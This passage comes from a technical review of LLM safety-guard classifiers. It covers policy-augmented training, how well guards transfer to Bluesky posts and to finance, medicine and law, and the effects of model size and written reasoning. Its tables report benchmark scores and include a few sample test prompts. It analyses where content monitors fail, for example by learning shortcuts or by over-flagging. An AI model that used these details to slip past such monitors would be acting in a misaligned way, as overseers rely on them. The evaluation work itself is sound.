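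| Guideline editing | "Guess which of my colleagues is pregnant from their lunch orders." | 4 Privacy: should not reveal private addresses | Safe | 4 Privacy: should not reveal private addresses or infer people's health from their habits | Unsafe, category 4 |

In ordinary fine-tuning, the policy is the same in every example, so it gives no information about the answer and a guard can ignore it without losing accuracy. After guideline editing, 7,752 prompts appear twice with opposite answers. A guard that looked only at the prompt could get at most one of each pair right, which limits it to about 84% of the safe or unsafe labels in the combined data. After category deletion, the guard also has to check the policy to see which number now belongs to which category.

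Every example in the data with a thirteenth category or a rewritten definition is unsafe, so a guard could still learn the cruder shortcut that an altered policy usually means "unsafe", without understanding the alteration. Liu and colleagues edited guidelines only to make safe prompts unsafe, because an unsafe prompt may violate several categories and is therefore harder to make safe reliably.

Deleting categories can also turn an unsafe example into a safe one. When Inan and colleagues trained the original 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard, they removed every violated category from some examples and changed the answer to "safe". They also removed categories that the text didn't violate, and shuffled the numbering. Even so, replacing the guard's categories with OpenAI's only raised its AUPRC on the OpenAI set from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding a few examples per category raised it to 0.872.

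### Results on the unseen policies

Liu and colleagues applied the method to two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They compared each with its base model and with a version fine-tuned on Aegis in the ordinary way.

| Model | Training | F1 on Aegis | F1 on FinancialRisk | Transfer gap, points | Category F1 on FinancialRisk | Recall on Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None (base model) | 0.72 | 0.54 | 18 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
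| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.83 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None (base model) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The new method cut the 1-billion-parameter Llama's transfer gap from 16 points to 4 without lowering its score on Aegis. The model's F1 of 0.83 on FinancialRisk equals Granite-Guardian-3.1-8B's and is well above LlamaGuard-3-8B's 0.65. The model also improved on the least familiar categories, missing 45% of impartiality violations, down from 92%.

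Ordinary fine-tuning did, however, raise the Llama's F1 on FinancialRisk from 0.54 to 0.71, because the base model had been flagging nearly everything. The fine-tuned model lost the ability to name the category on FinancialRisk, where its category F1 was 0.02, compared with 0.80 on Aegis.

A likely reason is that the fine-tuned Llama memorised Aegis's category numbers. On Do-Not-Answer, it had a category F1 of 76% for illegal activity and no more than 4% for any of the other eleven categories. Illegal activity is number 3 in Do-Not-Answer's policy, and criminal planning is number 3 in Aegis's. The guard probably kept giving Aegis's numbers, which were right for this one category. The AILuminate result fits this explanation less well. The guard's category F1 there was only 16%, even though eight of the numbers in AILuminate's policy, as the paper prints it, also match similar categories in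 Aegis. The evaluation may have used a different order from the printed one.

Augmented Policy Training raised the Llama's category F1 on FinancialRisk to 0.39. This is better evidence that the guard uses the policy than the rise in ordinary F1, because flagging more prompts could raise ordinary F1 but would not help the guard give the right category number. The score is still lower than ShieldGemma-2B's 0.44 and LlamaGuard-3-8B's 0.53. It also varies a lot between categories, from 82% for personal information, which is in the Aegis policy, to 7% for defamation, which isn't.

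The results for Gemma-2-2B are weaker. Its F1 on FinancialRisk recovered to 0.80, about the same as the 0.81 it had before any guard training. Recall was 0.81, up from 0.61 with ordinary fine-tuning, but precision fell from 0.97 to 0.80. On Do-Not-Answer, recall fell from 0.64 to 0.57. An operator who already had the base model would gain mainly on familiar policies and in naming categories.

Some of the improvement may come from the guard flagging more readily. Guideline editing raises the unsafe share of the training data from 51% to 67%, which could lower the guard's effective threshold for flagging. The Llama model's precision on FinancialRisk fell from 0.99 to 0.90. But its false-positive rate there was at most about 6%, and its precision on Aegis rose slightly, so it wasn't flagging indiscriminately. Comparing the two versions at the same false-positive rate would show how much of the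 gain remains.

FinancialRisk was not completely "unseen", because Liu and colleagues used 800 of its prompts, separate from the test prompts, as validation data while they developed their models. Their instructions to Claude also named financial services as one area from which to draw new categories. There is no sign that Claude wrote mostly financial rules, since the categories it added most often were manipulation (about 30%), and deception and impersonation (about 10% each). *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) lists Do-Not-Answer among the sources of Aegis's prompts, so the training data may contain some of Do-Not-Answer's test items.

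### Which edits produced the gain

Liu and colleagues trained more versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama to separate the effects of the two edits. They also duplicated the original data to test whether the guard was just benefiting from more training examples.

| Training data | Precision on FinancialRisk | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Aegis data | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Original data, duplicated | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
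| With category shuffling | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| With category deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With deletion and guideline editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| With deletion, guideline editing and shuffling | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Deleting categories accounts for half of the 12-point improvement. Shuffling them helped only slightly and added nothing to the full method. Duplicating data didn't help, so dataset size doesn't explain the improvement.

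Guideline editing failed when used alone. The guard caught every violation, but half of its flags were wrong. It flagged far too many benign prompts but must have passed some, because at most about 39% of the prompts are harmful, and flagging every prompt would give a precision of 0.39 or less. Liu and colleagues' description of the guard as predicting that everything is unsafe therefore can't be literally true.

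The cruder shortcut described earlier probably explains this. With guideline editing alone, nearly every altered policy in training has the answer "unsafe", and the policy in FinancialRisk is entirely new to the guard. Category deletion adds thousands of altered policies with the answer "safe", which makes the shortcut less reliable. A version that also turned unsafe examples safe might work even better, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

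### Medical and regulatory policies

The paper's appendix has results on two more benchmarks, both made up entirely of unsafe prompts. MedSafetyBench has 900 prompts under nine categories drawn from principles of medical ethics, and AIR-Bench 2024 has 4,395 prompts based on government regulations and company policies.

| Model | Recall on MedSafetyBench | Category F1 on MedSafetyBench | Recall on AIR-Bench | Category F1 on AIR-Bench |
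|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base model | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The near-perfect recall on MedSafetyBench is weak evidence of transfer. A guard that flagged everything would score 1.00, and the base model, which flags almost everything on FinancialRisk, already scored 0.95. The category F1 of 0.14 suggests that the new guard rarely identified the medical rule a prompt broke. AIR-Bench gives better support for the method, because both recall and category F1 were well above those of ordinary fine-tuning. Even there, LlamaGuard-3-1B named the categories more accurately than the new guard.

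### Other ways to vary the policy

Several newer systems use similar edits. Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the labels supplied to their 0.3-billion-parameter GLiGuard and dropped each one with a probability of 15%, which changes the list of labels but not their meaning. *AdaGuard* (2026) goes further. Some of its training examples change a rule's permissions, conditions, thresholds or exceptions while keeping the recorded interaction the same. Others keep the policy and change a fact, such as whether the user had authorisation. Its policies have between 1 and 100 rules.

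*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea to images and avoids the imbalance in Liu and colleagues' data. Each of its 1,908 training groups pairs one image with a policy that should block it and another that should allow it, so half of the answers are "block" and half are "pass". A guard can't do well on these pairs by blocking whenever a policy is unfamiliar.

A guard trained on many policies can outperform a general model on a new policy. In Li, Zhao and Xiao's results on PolicyGuardBench, a set of rule violations by web agents, the general model Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 53.5. DynaGuard-4B scored 77.0 and LPG-4B 77.9, although neither was trained on that benchmark. ShieldGemma-9B, which was trained on a fixed taxonomy, scored 34.7. These guards also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on varied policies.

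Adding policy data to an existing training set has produced smaller gains on new policies. Ghosh and colleagues added 1,080 dialogues in which a chatbot had to keep to permitted topics, and their 8-billion-parameter guard improved on four categories absent from its training taxonomy. Its F1 rose from 0.722 to 0.748 for financial advice and from 0.895 to 0.941 for medical advice. In *UniGuard*, adding policies from the training half of PolicyGuardBench raised a 0.6-billion-parameter guard's score on the test half from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two other benchmarks, ATBench and DynaBench, barely improved.

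## Guards moved to social media and professional subjects

The tests in the previous section changed the policy, but most of the texts were still requests to a chatbot. On social media, both the texts and the rules are new to a chatbot's guard. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested two guards on posts from Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has four subsets of 1,000 posts:

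- **Random posts** are a sample of everything people posted between March and December 2025.
- **Moderated posts** already had a label from Bluesky's own moderation service. They are spread evenly over nine labels, such as threat, rude and nudity.
- **Near-moderated posts** had no label but closely resembled the moderated ones. The researchers found them by comparing embeddings of 40 million posts.
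- **Safe posts** come from the verified accounts of news organisations, universities, governments and similar bodies.

Two researchers independently labelled every post using Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, along with 83.7% of the moderated ones, 34.6% of the near-moderated ones and none of the safe ones. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81), though no professional moderators took part.

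### Two guards on Bluesky posts

Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, classified the posts under its own taxonomy and then under Bluesky's policy. The researchers compared it with Llama 4 Scout, the general model it derives from. The other guard, Shieldstral, has 3 billion parameters and was built to accept any policy. They compared it with a general Mistral model that has 24 billion parameters.

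| Model and policy | Harmful random posts caught, of 24 | Benign random posts flagged, of 964 | F1 | F1 if half the posts were harmful | Safe posts flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 10 | 104 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 15.3 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 20 | 46 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 23 | 315 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 7.3 |
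| Mistral 24B, Bluesky policy | 21 | 75 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.6 |

The counts are inferred from the published percentages, which are all consistent with 988 scored posts, 24 of them harmful. The fifth column changes only the share of harmful posts and keeps each model's recall and false-positive rate the same.

The small share of harmful posts explains much of the low F1 scores. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.24 on these posts, compared with an average of 0.825 on the five prompt sets in GLiGuard's tests. With equal numbers of harmful and benign posts, the same error rates would give it 0.64.

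But even with Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard caught fewer harmful posts than its base model, Scout, and flagged more benign ones. A different threshold couldn't have fixed this, because raising it until the guard flagged as few benign posts as Scout could only have reduced the 12 harmful posts it caught. The result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned guards overfit the policies they were trained on. Guard training may not be the whole cause, though, because Meta made the guard by pruning Scout, which is far larger.

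Twenty-four harmful posts is a small sample, but the other subsets contain hundreds.

| Model and policy | Recall on moderated posts | F1 | Recall on near-moderated posts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
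| Mistral 24B, Bluesky policy | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Flagging every post | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Llama Guard missed roughly half of the harmful posts in both subsets. F1 on the moderated posts is a weak measure of the other models, because a model that flagged every post would score 0.91. Scout and the Mistral model did clearly better than both guards on the near-moderated posts, which are a better test.

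Shieldstral had the opposite problem to Llama Guard. It caught at least 96% of harmful posts in every subset but flagged a third of the benign random posts, so 93% of its flags in that subset were wrong. The set-up probably contributed, because Shieldstral answered ten questions about each post, one per label, and a single score of 0.5 or more was enough to flag it. If each question had a false-positive rate of 4% and the errors were independent, ten questions would flag 34% of benign posts. A higher threshold might help, but Majumdar and colleagues report only the default. Shieldstral and the Mistral model also differ eightfold in size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of guard training.

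### What changes between a prompt and a post

A prompt usually asks for something, so a guard has to judge what the answer could be used for, but a post can be harmful in itself. "How do I find out where my ex lives?" is a risky request, whereas "My ex is a worthless liar" asks for nothing and may still be an attack on a person. Moving from prompts to posts changes P(x), the distribution of texts, and adds harm categories that matter less to a chatbot. Llama Guard often missed targeted insults, even though the Bluesky policy it received defines rudeness. Meta's older 8-billion-parameter guard had the same weakness with the profanity in FinancialRisk, so the format of a post can't be the only reason.

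Posts also lose their context more easily. The same reply can be a joke between friends or an insult from a stranger, and a link may lead to the harmful material. Without the thread, the correct label for the same text may change, which is a shift in P(y|x). ModerationBench can't measure how much this affects guards' accuracy, because the researchers also labelled each post without its thread or links. Missing context may still explain why they judged some moderated posts safe, since Bluesky's moderators could have seen more of the conversation.

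Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, removed most of these difficulties by keeping only English text posts and excluding replies, links and images. Three general models with 9 to 30 billion parameters then caught 81–97% of the rule-breaking posts and passed 91–100% of the others. The test was easier than ModerationBench and didn't include any guards. Even so, if 2.4% of posts on a live platform were harmful, a model that caught 97% of them and passed 91% of the rest would raise nearly four false flags for every correct one.

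Images change the input distribution, P(x), more drastically. Bluesky uses an image classifier to assign six of the nine labels in ModerationBench, including nudity and graphic media. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral both accept images, but many small guards accept only text, so they would not receive the evidence for most of these labels.

Finally, each platform has its own rules, which also shifts P(y|x). Bluesky permits consensual adult content if it is correctly labeled, and it labels even non-sexual nudity. "Unsafe" in ModerationBench therefore often means "needs a label", while to a chatbot's operator it usually means "should be blocked". Llama Guard classified several nude images as not explicit, which might be correct under a chatbot's policy but is wrong under Bluesky's.

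Supplying Bluesky's policy reduced Llama Guard's false flags on safe posts from 15.3% to 4.5%. But in the balanced calculation above, it raised Llama Guard's score only from 0.55 to 0.64, about a quarter of the way to Scout's 0.89. The policy text itself may explain some of the remaining gap. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so Majumdar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write some of them from the image classifier's documentation. However, Scout also had to work with a reconstructed policy and used it much better.

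### Specialist training data

Moving a guard to professional subjects changes the vocabulary and the kinds of harm, but not the format. *ExpGuard* introduces a 7-billion-parameter guard for finance, medicine and law. Of its 56,653 training examples, 19,907 are about these subjects and the rest are general. Its test set has 2,275 items: 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal.

The developers built the specialist data from 2,646 technical terms collected from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote harmful and benign prompts around each term, such as a request for ways to hide high "haircuts", the reductions that lenders apply to an asset's value. Three other language models then assigned each prompt a harm category, and the developers kept a prompt only if at least two models agreed.

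Human experts checked the labels on the financial test items but not on the medical or legal ones. These experts were bank employees who co-wrote the paper, and their labels agreed closely with the models' (a kappa of 0.89 for prompts). But they could see the models' label while choosing their own, which may have raised the agreement.

ExpGuard scored an F1 of 93.3 out of 100 on the specialist prompts, and WildGuard, the next best, scored 84.4. The scores aren't directly comparable because the test data came from the same process as ExpGuard's training data. The test is therefore represented data for ExpGuard but transfer data for WildGuard, in both source and subject.

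Several general moderation services scored almost nothing.

| Service | Specialist prompts, F1 | WildGuard's test prompts, F1 | OpenAI moderation set, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.5 | 1.8 | 68.4 |
| Perspective | 0.3 | 4.1 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5 | 12.1 | 79.0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1 | 31.7 | 80.6 |

ExpGuard describes these results as a severe limitation on specialised content. Technical vocabulary can't be the main reason, because the services also did badly on WildGuard's general prompts. They mostly detect abusive, sexual or violent language, and a polite request for help with tax evasion contains none. The difference between posts and prompts matters here too, but these classifiers were moved from posts to prompts rather than the reverse.

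A guard can also have a low F1 score despite some ability to recognise the harm. ShieldGemma-9B had an F1 score of 2.4 on the financial prompts at its normal threshold. With a threshold that flagged 5% of benign prompts, it would have caught 62% of the harmful ones.

### What the ablation shows

The developers retrained ExpGuard three times, leaving out one part of the training data each time (an ablation).

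| Training data | Specialist prompts, F1 | Specialist responses, F1 | Public prompts, average F1 | Public responses, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 78.5 |
| Without specialist data | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| Without real users' prompts | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.1 | 77.9 |
| Without human-written safety data | 93.4 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 73.9 |

Removing the general, human-written safety data lowered scores on the public benchmarks by more than 4 points but did not lower them on the specialist prompts. Removing the specialist data lowered scores by 8 points on the specialist prompts and by less than 1 point on the public benchmarks.

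These results at least partly reflect which data were represented in training, although the developers describe the human-written data as important for generalisation. The human-written data come from two collections, HH-RLHF and Aegis 2.0. Three of the five public response benchmarks are related to them: one is the Aegis 2.0 test set, BeaverTails is based on HH-RLHF, and SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails. Without the two collections, some of the test data are therefore no longer represented in training. Similarly, adding specialist examples makes finance, medicine and law familiar but doesn't show that the guard could handle a fourth profession. Training on two of the subjects and testing on the third would measure that, but the developers didn't try it.

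Evaluating the version trained without specialist data comes closest to a transfer test. That version scores 85.3 on specialist prompts, slightly above WildGuard's 84.4, so general training already covers most of what this test requires.

ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 15.3 points on specialist responses, yet removing the specialist training data lowered its score by only 0.7 points. That drop is within the variation between training runs, whose scores ranged from 91.4 to 93.3, so most of ExpGuard's lead on responses must come from something else. One possible source is the labelling. The same three models also labelled the general training data, so the guard would learn the test's standard of harm even without specialist examples.

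Smaller versions of ExpGuard kept most of their accuracy on the specialist test. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 89.6 on specialist prompts, 3.7 points below the 7-billion-parameter version, but was 7.8 points below it on public prompts. On responses, it matched the larger version on the specialist test but scored 8.8 points lower on the public sets. The public sets are also partly represented in the training data, so the loss on entirely new sources could be greater.

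### Variation across subjects and categories

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on a much wider range of subjects with *GuardSet-X*, a benchmark called *PolyGuard* in the conference version of the paper. They collected more than 150 real policies in eight domains and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with safe examples on the same topic, so the texts are synthetic, including those in the social media domain.

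These are the F1 scores of six of the guards, out of 100. The social media column covers messaging platforms only.

| Guard | Social media | GDPR | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3, 1B | 46.7 | 50.9 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 16.5 | 26.8 |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
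| WildGuard, 7B | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| LlamaGuard 3, 8B | 61.2 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| LlamaGuard 4, 12B | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |

LlamaGuard 4's score ranges from 6.0 on rules from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, to 83.5 on cybersecurity. The 3-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian varies far less and has the highest finance score of all 19 guards, but it still scores 27 points lower on code than on finance.

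The smallest LlamaGuard seems the steadiest guard only because it was close to guessing. Its F1 and recall imply a precision of 48–50% in every domain, about what random flagging would achieve, since about half of the examples are harmful. Kang and colleagues point out that it has a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.485 compared with 0.423) and conclude that larger guards aren't always better. This comparison is poor evidence for that, because random flagging would also beat the larger guard's average on a balanced test.

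Scores vary just as much within a domain. The guards' average F1 on examples based on Instagram's rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Hate speech is a standard category in guard taxonomies and impersonation is much less common, so differences in training data are a likely cause. But Kang and colleagues didn't test the guards' base models, which would have helped show whether the impersonation examples are simply harder.

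Llama Guard's coverage grew across successive versions, but not every category improved. Average F1 on the Instagram examples rose from 0.294 for the original to 0.605 for LlamaGuard 4, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. On hate speech, LlamaGuard 4 scored 0.734, slightly below LlamaGuard 3's 0.777. The versions also have different base models, so the added categories may not explain all of the improvement.

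GuardSet-X also gives some evidence that guards do worse when context is missing. Kang and colleagues compared conversations with single statements and instructions for the 14 guards that had usable scores. Twelve did better on conversations about code, and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity. The average gain was over 5 points of F1. The conversations may also have made the harmful intent more explicit, but the result suggests that a guard for social media should receive the thread as well as the post.

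## Whether larger models or written reasoning transfer better

An operator who expects unfamiliar data could choose a larger guard, or one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Both options make every check slower and more expensive, so the gain on unfamiliar data has to be large enough to justify the delay and expense.

### Fourteen guards of different sizes

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guards, with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters, on their 79,331 items. A Qwen guard with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe items. The two largest guards, Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion), caught 33% and 25%.

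The paper describes the relationship between size and recall as inverse, but the correlation it reports is slightly positive (r = 0.21, p = 0.48). With only 14 guards, the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so a fairly strong benefit from size is still possible. The result also depends heavily on the two largest guards, without which the correlation is about 0.64. It falls to about 0.46 if you also leave out MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier with the lowest recall.

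Comparing guards from different model families can't isolate the effect of size, because the guards also differ in base model, training data, taxonomy and threshold. Several of these differences affect the ranking here.

Differences in taxonomy probably matter most. About 73% of the unsafe items, and all of the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with toxicity scores from Google's Perspective service. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench but only 22% of the unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts. It caught 12% of the profanity, which isn't a category in the MLCommons taxonomy it uses. Its own policy may allow many of the items it missed.

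The guards also differ in how readily they flag items. The published precision and recall imply that the Qwen guard flagged 46% of the safe items and gpt-oss-safeguard about 7%. If you average each guard's recall with the share of safe items it passed, the Qwen guard drops from first place to seventh, and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard comes first. If the Qwen guard's "controversial" label is counted as safe instead of unsafe, its recall falls to 46.75%, which would rank tenth.

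GuardReasoner-3B was trained to reason in writing, but the evaluators asked it for a one-word answer. Its tenth place is therefore weak evidence about how well reasoning guards perform.

### Size within one model family

Comparing model sizes within a family removes most of these differences. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained seven versions of a guard called StreamGuard, three based on Llama, two on Gemma and two on Qwen, all on the same datasets.

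StreamGuard checks a response while the main model is still writing it. To create the training targets, the researchers cut each response off partway and had four general models write four continuations each. Qwen3Guard-8B scored the 16 completed responses, and the average score became the target for the unfinished one. The guard therefore learns to predict how harmful the finished response is likely to be.

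Kavumba and colleagues use "transfer" differently from this section, to mean reusing training targets across model families. They built the targets around the way Llama models split text into tokens, then used them to train Gemma and Qwen models. The test data behind their "transfer" results may be familiar or new.

The smallest version, a Gemma model with 0.3 billion parameters, scored 85.2 on responses from BeaverTails, close to the 87.2 of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma. It was much further behind on XSTest (76.1 compared with 87.2) and WildGuard (67.1 compared with 76.3), and its largest loss, 13.9 points, was on prompts from ToxicChat. Of these four datasets, only XSTest was absent from its training data, so the smallest model fell well behind on familiar data as well as new data.

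This table extends the comparison to the other model sizes. It gives the average F1 gain on six tests from training sources (ToxicChat, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard prompts; BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard responses) and on six from other sources (OpenAI, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench prompts; HarmBench, SafeRLHF and XSTest responses). It omits the original Aegis set, which overlaps with Aegis 2.0.

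| Change in size | Average gain on represented data, points | Average gain on transfer data, points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 0.3 to 1 billion | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, 0.6 to 1.7 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama, 1 to 3 billion | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama, 3 to 8 billion | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The 0.3-billion-parameter guard did worse on nearly everything, with no sign of a particular weakness on new sources. Increasing model size beyond 1 billion parameters brought only small gains, though they were somewhat larger on transfer data.

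Much of that difference comes from HarmBench prompts. Without them, the Qwen guard's transfer gain falls to 1.5 points, about the same as its gain on represented data. Llama's total gain from 1 to 8 billion parameters would still be larger on transfer data (2.4 points) than on represented data (1.0). SafeRLHF also shares prompts with BeaverTails, so it is less new than the others. These results are weak evidence that larger models transfer better.

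On FinancialRisk, where the policy was new, the larger versions of LlamaGuard-3 and ShieldGemma also had smaller transfer gaps, by 3 to 5 points. Further increases in size don't always help, even on standard benchmarks. In the published scores that Kavumba and colleagues collected, ShieldGemma averages 70.4 on prompts at 9 billion parameters and 70.0 at 27 billion.

The step up to 1 billion parameters looks worthwhile for an operator. On an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the larger Gemma guard took 3.7 milliseconds per decision and the smaller one took 2.4. Moving from the 1-billion-parameter Llama guard to the 8-billion one increased the delay from 3.2 to 9.5 milliseconds and gained less than 3 points on transfer data.

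### General models as judges

A much larger general model can also act as a judge, without any guard training. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared general models with specialised safeguards on the BELLS benchmark. Some specialised systems detected almost none of the harmful questions asked without a jailbreak. General models did far better when simply asked whether the question was harmful.

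Size is only one possible reason that smaller models score lower. Some specialised systems, like Protect AI's detector, were not built to catch plain harmful questions. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports an F1 of 8.5 on Aegis 2.0 prompts for Llama Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter detector of this kind, and 77.3 for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which covers ordinary harmful requests.

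A general judge doesn't have to be huge, which weakens the objection that such judges are too slow and expensive to check every message. In tests by Li and colleagues, the general model Qwen3-8B averaged 92.7% accuracy on the four datasets that were new to their own guard. LlamaGuard-3-8B averaged 91.8%, ShieldGemma-9B 91.3% and Qwen3Guard-8B 90.7%.

Written reasoning is still slow. Qwen3-8B wrote about 371 words per check on the researchers' familiar datasets, while LlamaGuard-3-8B wrote one or two. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, averaged a shorter 142 words but was only 86.9% accurate on the new datasets. An operator reviewing yesterday's conversations can wait for several hundred words of reasoning, but a live chatbot usually can't, especially if it needs separate checks on the prompt and the response.

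### Roblox's guard with and without rationales

Roblox trained an 8-billion-parameter guard on 384,233 examples, about two thirds of which included a rationale. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the rationales using the taxonomy of each example's source dataset. Roblox varied the order of the rationale, verdict and category so that the guard would not depend on one format. Nearly half of the examples were synthetic. Language models wrote prompts from Roblox's own policy, produced responses to them and labelled the results.

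The developers then retrained the guard without the rationales, and separately without the synthetic data. The scores in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* don't support the claim in their caption that chain-of-thought (written step-by-step reasoning) is critical for out-of-domain generalisation.

| Test set | Novelty for this guard | Full guard, F1 | Without rationales | Without synthetic data |
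|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 responses | Represented | 86.0 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| BeaverTails responses | Represented | 87.3 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| WildGuard responses | Represented | 80.6 | 79.4 | 68.3 |
| ToxicChat prompts | New source | 79.1 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| XSTest prompts | New source | 86.4 | 87.6 | 77.1 |
| SafeRLHF responses | New source | 69.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| HarmBench responses | New source | 85.7 | 81.8 | No valid output |
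| OpenAI moderation set | New source | 70.3 | 67.0 | 49.2 |
| RobloxGuard-Eval responses | Policy represented | 79.6 | 82.3 | 20.3 |

Removing the rationales lowered the average score on the developers' four out-of-domain sets (ToxicChat, XSTest, SafeRLHF and HarmBench) by only about half a point, and two of the scores rose. On the five tests drawn from the guard's public training sources (the three above, plus Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard prompts), the average fell by 1.7 points. If rationales helped at all, they helped more on data from the training sources. The developers don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

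Removing the synthetic data lowered scores far more, especially on RobloxGuard-Eval, the developers' own test set. Policy experts labelled its 2,872 prompt and response pairs under Roblox's rules. The guard without synthetic data scored 20.3, similar to three guards from other developers, WildGuard (15.1), NemoGuard-8B (23.6) and BingoGuard-8B (25.9). LlamaGuard-3-8B scored only 3.5, while ShieldGemma scored 55.5 and the general model GPT-4o scored 66.3.

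These scores are very low. A guard that flagged every item would score 47, even though only 31% of the items break a rule. The guards evidently miss most of the violations.

But more than a quarter of those violations fall under political figures, sensitive real-world events, or directing users off the platform, all of which an ordinary chatbot's policy might allow. The low scores therefore show that the guards fail to apply Roblox's policy, and are weaker evidence that they can't recognise harm.

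The test also provides little evidence of how well guards handle the most unusual categories in Roblox's taxonomy. Seven categories, including paid random items and donation requests, have five or fewer examples each and 25 in total, so a guard could miss all 25 and still score well.

Roblox's own score of 79.6 doesn't measure transfer to a new policy, because the synthetic training data came from the same policy. The drop to 20.3 suggests that training on public datasets alone, even with rationales, didn't teach the guard to apply Roblox's rules.

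### The same guard trained with and without reasoning

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning more directly. Na trained the same base model twice on the same 127,465 examples from the GuardReasoner project, each of which has a written chain of reasoning and a verdict. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. The training schedule and optimiser were the same for both.

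A third model, LeanGuard, is an encoder with 395 million parameters. It reads the whole text in one pass and outputs labels directly, so it can't write any reasoning.

| Base model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (LeanGuard) | 395 million | Not applicable | 82.90 |

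Each score is an average over three training runs. It combines F1 scores on three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses, and refusals.

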